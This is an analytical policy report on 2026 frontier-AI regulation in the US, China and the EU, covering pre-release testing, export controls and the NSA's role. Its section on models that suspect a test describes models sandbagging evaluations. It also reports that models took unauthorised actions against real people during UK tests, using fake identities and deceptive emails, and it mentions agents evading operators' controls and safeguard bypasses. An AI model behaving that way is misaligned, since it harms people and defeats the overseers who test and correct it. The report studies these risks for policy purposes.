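Publishing weights online would count as an export, but the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, notes that no procedure yet exists for technology and that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for about that long at the White House's request. Colville argues that even if the licences turn out to be a formality, the ministries could later use them to delay or block a release.

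The same draft has a shorter list of exports that it would ban outright. The list includes systems with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, escaping test environments or copying themselves, unless they are already public. This is the closest Chinese policy comes to a limit based on dangerous capabilities, but it would apply only to exports, so a company could still use a listed system within China.

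The ministry says the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk reads the part on frontier models mainly as protection for intellectual property. The thresholds fit ChinaTalk's reading better, because size and popularity are poor measures of danger. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a law firm's guide to the revision, stresses that only the registration duty is in force. The bans, licences and exemptions are still proposals.

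Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that China may further limit open-weight models by regulating them in tiers according to risk. TC260's framework already describes the basic problem that users can remove an open model's safeguards and the developer can't send a fix to every copy.

### What Chinese developers test and publish

Leading American companies publish the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities, but Chinese companies mostly do not. Chow's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* quotes a person familiar with the work who said DeepSeek had tested its models for such risks internally. DeepSeek did not announce the findings. Several Chinese companies signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, in which developers promised to publish safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found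 in 2025 that none of them had done so, though it called compliance elsewhere patchy too.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to China's DeepSeek, America's xAI and France's Mistral. Anthropic earned the highest grade, partly for its transparency. The index gives credit for publishing, so it may underrate companies that test in private, but outsiders have no good way to credit private tests.

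State-backed institutes and independent groups fill part of the gap. Shanghai AI Lab published its own tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Concordia AI tracks models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks (*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*). CAICT, a state-backed testing body, has extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*) and invites companies to register for assessment (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). China's official counterpart to the American and British safety institutes is weaker. In 2025 it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, 2025).

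Chinese AI developers were becoming more cautious in 2026, at least about hacking. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's cyber abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, but conceded that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were released. In the autumn, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Moonshot had curbed its Kimi models' offensive cyber abilities and that ByteDance had created a safety department.

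These steps resemble what American companies do voluntarily. But the Asia Society found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. Some people it spoke to blamed American chip controls, which leave labs with less compute for testing. Testing and training do draw on the same supply, but companies that want more chips also have an interest in making this argument.

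### Is Chinese approval a comparable cost?

Supporters of American rules can point out that China already requires a form of pre-release approval that the United States lacks. Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot off the market, and 988 services have gone through the process. By most estimates, China's leading models have nevertheless stayed within three to nine months of American ones, which would be hard to explain if prior approval ruined a country's AI industry.

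But the Chinese case is weak evidence about the effects of broader rules. The filing requirement covers only services offered to the public in China, so while a company waits, it can use a model internally, build its successor and sell access abroad. Like other delays that affect only release, the filing barely slows research. Chinese developers may also keep up partly by copying American models, in which case they might have done even better without the filing.

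The opposite reading is that Chinese approval does little about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and that the state can relax it whenever it likes. The state has already relaxed its requirements once, in 2023. The regulator's first draft, in April that year, required a security assessment of every provider before launch. Three months later, after Baidu, Xiaomi and others objected, the final text covered all services offered to the public in China but required the assessment only of those that could influence opinion or mobilise people, according to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions. No court or legislature blocked that change, and none would stop Beijing from exempting a favoured company or a military project.

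Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a cycle in which Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically behind and tightens it when it feels strong. This pattern suggests that if an American safety rule helped China catch up, Beijing would regulate more. Singer and Sheehan warn against relying on the pattern, however, because China has had both technological confidence and a weak economy since DeepSeek's success, and these push policy in opposite directions.

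By 2026 Beijing seemed to be growing more confident. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees its tighter regulation and willingness to slow model releases as part of a competition that it expects to last a decade. A few weeks of delay are easier to tolerate over that period than in a race expected to end soon.

China could also add tests for dangerous capabilities faster than the United States could, because its regulator already receives filings from developers and can refuse them. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that China's stated goals call for every frontier company to publish a safety policy and test new models for dangerous capabilities. For now, Chinese developers face a real regulatory burden before release, but very little of it addresses the harms that an American testing rule would address.

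### European duties for American models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does address those harms. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The European Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold. It must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

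These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If ChinaTalk's figure of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is right, they also cover the largest Chinese models offered in Europe, although fines are harder to collect from companies with few assets there.

A code of practice explains in more detail how to comply with the Act. Companies may sign it or show compliance in another way. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce systemic risk, as METR notes in a comparison with California's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the European regime covers more models than any American state law and a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. But the Act does not require an outside evaluator,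 and a company does not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

The Act excludes AI systems that a government or company uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army or intelligence agency can therefore adopt an AI system for those purposes without meeting the Act's requirements. However, a developer that sells the same general-purpose model to the public still has duties for that model. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it has much less effect on what a company does with an unreleased model.

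In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to reduce the burden on business. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk applications, such as systems that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It kept the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Commission gained the power to enforce in August 2026.

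It is too early to judge how well the duties work. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index despite being subject to the world's most extensive AI law. But the institute published those grades just before enforcement began.

### How much of an American rule would be new?

Nearly every American and European law or proposal that CSIS examined requires developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models for dangerous capabilities and take steps to reduce the risks. California and New York impose similar duties. A US federal law with the same requirements would add little work for a company that already sells in Europe, apart from adjusting to different definitions and deadlines.

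Neither the EU nor China requires developers to wait for a government to test a model for catastrophic risks, or to delay using a new model in their own research. Heavier measures such as licensing or a 60-day hold on internal use would therefore burden American companies but not their Chinese rivals.

An American rule would also be harder for American companies to avoid than a European one. A company that finds the EU's duties too slow or expensive to meet can launch there late, or not at all, and still release its model everywhere else. Giving up its home market would cost it far more.

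## Why does the United States ask for pre-release access without requiring it?

In 2026 the Trump administration wanted early warning of models that could break into computer systems, but the president did not want a rule that might slow American developers. Voluntary access met both goals, at least in theory. It was also the easiest option, because the leading developers already let the government test their models and existing law probably could not support a compulsory system.

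The arrangement may be less voluntary than it looks. The government buys AI, controls exports and helps decide which firms see sensitive models early, so a developer has good reasons to grant access.

### The alarm over Mythos Preview

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview only with the government and a small group of technology and financial firms, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because of the model's hacking skill. In April Bessent and the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting at the Treasury to warn them about the model. Bessent said afterwards that some banks were doing a better job of cybersecurity than others (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*).

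Around the end of the month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings about such models, one with technology and security companies and one with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described the administration as rethinking its hard line against safety measures.

The alarm could support opposite policies. If attackers would soon have similar tools, banks and hospitals needed Mythos quickly to find their own flaws first, but each additional user made a leak more likely. The White House reportedly chose caution and blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access, in effect licensing the model without a written standard. Kahn (2026) points out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that the White House did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although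 tests by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute put that model close to Mythos in ability.

### Five agreements with CAISI

On 5 May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements from 2024 to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. Meta was not among the five companies.

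CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers also supply versions with reduced safeguards, and that the new agreements allow testing in classified settings. Reduced safeguards matter because an ordinary version may refuse to write an attack even when it is able to. A spy who stole the weights could train those refusals away, so the government needs to know what the model can do without them.

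No law backs the agreements or CAISI itself, which Congress has never formally established. CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April officials pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months.

Kahn notes that CAISI's experts may also lack access to classified information, or the knowledge of advanced hacking found in parts of the security establishment. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI model* (2026) reports that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed in May over who should test models.

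### The order Trump did not sign

The White House considered much stronger measures that spring. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted a formal government review of new models, while others wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported a proposal to make testing a condition of winning government contracts, as well as an earlier draft that would have required early access. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, publicly suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles rebuked him, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

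By 21 May officials had drafted a voluntary plan. It would have let the government study new models for up to 90 days before release, with the National Security Agency (NSA) running classified evaluations. Security testers in finance, healthcare and other critical sectors would also have had access, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the plan.

Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony, while some invited executives were on their way to Washington. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He added that the order "could have been a blocker", according to the fuller transcript in Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

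Accounts conflict over who changed Trump's mind. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, attended briefings on the draft that week and reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting would in effect be a licensing system and slow the release of new models, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. The Washington Post reported that last-minute calls from Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed Trump's mind. According to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026), Musk and Meta both denied this, saying the conversations took place only after Trump had decided.

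Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. One of its sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* adds that the lobbying was well received at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office.

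An industry source raised narrower objections with Axios. The source asked why the Treasury should lead the search for software flaws when other agencies normally do that work, and whether a company that had given its model to the U.S. government for 90 days could still share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

Trump's stated reason is the competitiveness argument, but he applied it to a draft that required nothing. A developer could have declined and released its model the same day. The draft would have threatened the American lead only if companies felt unable to decline. Sacks made that point, and it is a better argument than Trump's. If every developer had felt obliged to hold a finished model for the full 90 days, the delay would have been about as long as the lowest estimates of that lead.

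Trump was also under pressure from supporters who wanted more government control of AI. More than 60, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its poll deserves some caution. But The Daily Signal cites a poll by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies in which 82% of voters supported giving officials early access.

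### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a revised version. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The government's access fell from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had pushed for 14, and the Commerce Secretary joined the officials to be consulted. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with four steps:

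1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities. They consult White House officials and NIST.
2. The agencies work out how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building would qualify. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
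4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

In the second step, "such a determination" could mean choosing the threshold or deciding whether a given model passes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, which would have the NSA's director set the threshold and decide which models pass it.

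The 30 days also end earlier than most summaries suggest, at the release to trusted partners rather than to the public. If a developer then waited 13 days before the public release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, the public could get the model 43 days after the government did.

The order's licensing clause provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This is weaker than a ban. Officials can't cite the section as a legal basis for such a requirement, but another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. A third clause provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that felt coerced would have to sue on other grounds. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models worldwide.

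Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argues that even the voluntary part has a compulsory element. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he said a developer may decline to hand over its model but can't decline the "covered" label or contest a benchmark it isn't allowed to see. This matters most for models already on sale, which the NSA can test without the developer's help. The label has few direct consequences under the order, though customers and other agencies might start to treat it as a warning or a mark of quality.

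Early access is useful only if someone repairs the flaws that the models find. The order therefore created a clearinghouse under the Treasury, and the White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse depends on legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats, and Congress has recently extended those protections for only months at a time. A senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the protections lapsed, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The Congressional Research Service says that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

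### The NSA as tester and customer

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which aims mainly to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It tells them to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry, and buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one. The systems they adopt must be reliable and controllable. The memorandum also directs officials to help developers protect data centres and advanced AI, which could make it harder for a rival to steal American models.

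The order and the memorandum thus give the NSA two jobs: deciding which models are dangerous enough to need review, and using those same models, which it wants to do as soon as possible. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was already using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks, and was assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

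The two jobs can support each other, because people who use a model every day learn what it can do. They can also conflict. A bank wants every flaw fixed, while an agency that breaks into foreign networks may prefer to keep some flaws secret. An agency that depends on developers for its best tools may also hesitate to give them bad news.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the start of August and presented it on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others. They did not publish it or let attendees scan or photograph the final document, so companies have had to work largely from memory. Almost everything the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

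According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. That is wider than the order's cyber threshold, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source later summed up the definition as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

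During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. If "limited" means that engineers can't use the model for research, the review would slow research as well as delay the launch. If the model makes research 40% faster, losing it for 30 days would set the company back by about nine days. This restriction would also reduce the risks of internal use, which the order doesn't mention. But officials asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible, and by that stage engineers may have been using them for months.

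The framework leaves out open-weight models. On the day officials told companies about the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a security conference that he wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI, as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports. The exclusion is odd from a safety point of view, since developers can't withdraw open models once they are released. The best American open models trail closed ones by months, so the government will usually have seen similar abilities before, but in products whose safeguards users could not simply remove. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials said they were considering adding open-weight models later.

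Companies disagree about who benefits from the exclusion, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Some thought it would help developers trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reports that the final document also has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The Hugging Face breach, in which an internal OpenAI model played the main part, was such an incident.

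### How voluntary is it?

OpenAI submitted Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest category of cyber risk, to the government before releasing it in September. Altman called the review "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but neither side has to publish the results or even say that a review took place. Outsiders can't tell whether American reviewers saw the unprompted cyberattacks that the UK AI Security Institute found in its simulations, or whether OpenAI changed anything because of the review.

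The government's influence may go well beyond asking. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models or explain what rejection involved, and his account rests on private conversations. If it is right, Sacks correctly warned the president that voluntary vetting would turn into something like licensing, but the change took only months and happened under that same president.

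Companies could refuse, but they want to stay in the government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A developer that has seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's models has an obvious reason to cooperate. Informal pressure has some advantages over a law, since officials can apply it immediately and drop it when it isn't needed. But it gives a company no published standard to meet, no deadline and no formal decision to appeal. The company also can't easily tell whether its competitors face the same demands.

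Protect Democracy, which campaigns against authoritarian government, raises the fear of favouritism in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It says the administration has used regulatory power to set companies against each other and has retaliated against AI companies that limited how the government could use their technology. The difference in how officials treated Mythos and GPT-5.5 doesn't prove favouritism, but officials would have to explain such differences if there were published criteria.

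### What the security agencies gain

Security agencies can test things that a civilian body can't. They know which attacks work against real military and government networks, and much of that knowledge is classified. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the best models for dangerous abilities. CAISI, which the administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a budget of $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Scott Alexander guessed that a single company would spend $25 million on testing, more than twice CAISI's budget.

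Companies may also tell the NSA things they would not announce. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause that work, partly because China might steal it, but it isn't clear that all of them paused.

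On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that recent discoveries affected some of the cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat but urged companies to upgrade faster, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The episode is good evidence for early cooperation, because the government learned of the danger while there was still time to prepare, and a public disclosure rule might have alerted attackers at the same time. It also shows the limits of testing at release, since the discoveries came from research inside the companies.

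The voluntary route was also fast. Officials finished the framework two months after the order was signed, and OpenAI had submitted a major model by early September. Congress had not passed a comparable law by then.

### Risks and checks left out

The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that scored poorly on hacking would not meet the order's definition of a covered frontier model, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. The August framework's vaguer reference to national security risks may fill that gap, but nobody outside the process can be sure. CAISI's agreements cover biological and chemical risks separately.

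The US government has given some attention to loss of control, mostly by issuing advice. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices for cases where AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. The practices are voluntary, and developers face no penalty for ignoring them. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA, NIST Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes steps such as shutting down the behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government.

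Outside checks have weakened. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to ask about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, and by November the centre had stopped publishing research. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press. Some people think this arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics worry that political appointees could soften its findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that treating model safety as a security matter for the executive to decide in secret crowds out consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

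The Federation of American Scientists focuses on the NSA's role in both setting the evaluation standards and applying them, which leaves nobody with the right expertise in a position to catch the agency's mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and units of MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't take money from the developers they would judge. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres' review would help catch technical errors, but they work under Defense Department contracts, so they would be more independent of the AI companies than of the NSA.

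The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The order doesn't set out who deserves the head start from early access. A rural hospital may need it more than a large bank but have far fewer staff able to use it.

The order gives the government no power to stop a release. If a review found something alarming and the developer disagreed, officials would have to rely on persuasion or on laws written for other purposes. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary pact, but the administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

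### The argument for secrecy

Besides helping attackers, a published cyber benchmark might show China how advanced American offensive tools are, and developers could tune their models to its questions. Semafor's opinion piece *View* argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming, for both attack and defence, which a government would keep private anyway. It also questions whether anyone can yet certify a model as safe, so publishing the framework would reveal less than critics think.

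These arguments justify keeping the test secret, but not the rules around it. The order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified. Officials could disclose how long the review lasts, which offices carry it out, what legal authority it rests on and how they choose partners, all without helping a hacker. A White House official largely accepted that the framework is unclassified, but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

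Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the document in August and sued them on 1 September. It argued in its filing that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without seeing the federal ones, and that investors were making commitments under rules they couldn't read. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government soon released 132 pages but had blacked out nearly all of them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also wrote to the White House asking it to publish the document. Tim Harper, a policy specialist at the group, argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

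People who disagree about regulation have objected to the secrecy for different reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything Biden attempted. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, says a rulebook can't protect the public if only the companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency in charge. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that secrecy may also weaken the programme, because companies that officials did not brief may be reluctant to join.

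### When a model suspects a test

Models that can recognise a test weaken any review before release, voluntary or compulsory. A high score on the NSA's benchmark is strong evidence of danger, because a model can't fake the ability to break into a well-defended system. But a model could deliberately score too low to count as covered under the order. Testing a version with fewer safeguards addresses refusals, but it doesn't stop a model from hiding what it can do.

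Testers can also miss bad behaviour if they look only at the result. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that an agent can make a serious mistake during a task and still appear to finish it correctly. During cybersecurity tests in July, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol against real people and organisations, including the use of fake identities and deceptive emails. A benchmark that counted only successful break-ins would not have recorded these actions.

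Classified tests help a little because their questions are unlikely to be in a model's training data. The model may still detect that a situation looks artificial. Testers who make the situation more realistic, as the British institute did by allowing internet access, risk harming real targets. Monitoring after release would catch some problems that a 30-day review misses, but under the order the government asks developers for access only before release.

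## What happened when the government used security powers against a developer?

The US government used national security powers against Anthropic twice in 2026. In March the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to drop two restrictions on military use of its models. In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against hacking and wanted stronger ones.

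### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

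Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent to warn that users could get past the safeguards, as Amazon's own researchers had done with Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to harm the company. David Sacks said the administration then asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware quotes Sacks as saying the government acted "reluctantly". *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) takes its title from an official who complained that Anthropic had known a bypass was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said at launch that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to such bypasses.

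Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term includes foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, among them some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

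Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. But his letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Six days later, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do before he lifted the order.

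Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials thought even very strong safeguards were too weak for this model, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the evaluation.

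Anthropic also disputes how much the bypass revealed. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, including Kimi K2.7, made by China's Moonshot. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and Anthropic says every model it tested could do the same. If so, this bypass gave foreign spies nothing they couldn't get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. A bypass that unlocked everything the model could do would have been far more serious, and Anthropic says nobody had found one.

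### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick let the company give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable 5 remained under the June order. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

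On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the technique Amazon found in over 99% of cases. It also promised to:

- give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards;
- tell officials quickly about serious bypasses;
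- provide staff and computing power for joint research and government tests;
- help develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It isn't clear which of these promises the government demanded. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had credited Anthropic with agreeing to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", so they probably helped. The formal order lasted 18 days, but not everyone who had used Mythos 5 regained access when it ended. Although Anthropic no longer needed a licence, it was still coordinating with officials about restoring access for other American and international partners.

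Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses. It would score how much an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government drew very different conclusions from the same report.

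### What users lost

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could return to whatever they had used the week before. Some say they suffered badly. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. It is surprising that a business could depend so heavily on such a new model, and no court tested the claim.

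The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more for security. Its users were trying to find flaws in important systems before attackers did, and most of them had to work without it for at least two weeks. Axios reports that the shutdown also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

Some problems remained after the models returned. The new classifier blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one, although Fable 5 passes these to an older model instead of refusing. Businesses also learned that the government could suddenly remove a product they relied on. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised that if using a model counts as an export, a company might have to control which of its foreign employees can use the model, even through internal tools. Many companies would find this difficult, since they don't sort their software users by nationality.

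### Does using a model count as exporting it?

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets officials require a licence by "is informed" letter when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China, usually naming particular buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the June order unprecedented in breadth because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

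The first legal difficulty is whether an AI model counts as controlled "technology", which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter never identified that other item.

An export normally means sending something out of the country, but the deemed-export rule extends the term to the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If an American engineer gives controlled designs to a Russian colleague in California, the law treats the designs as exported to Russia.

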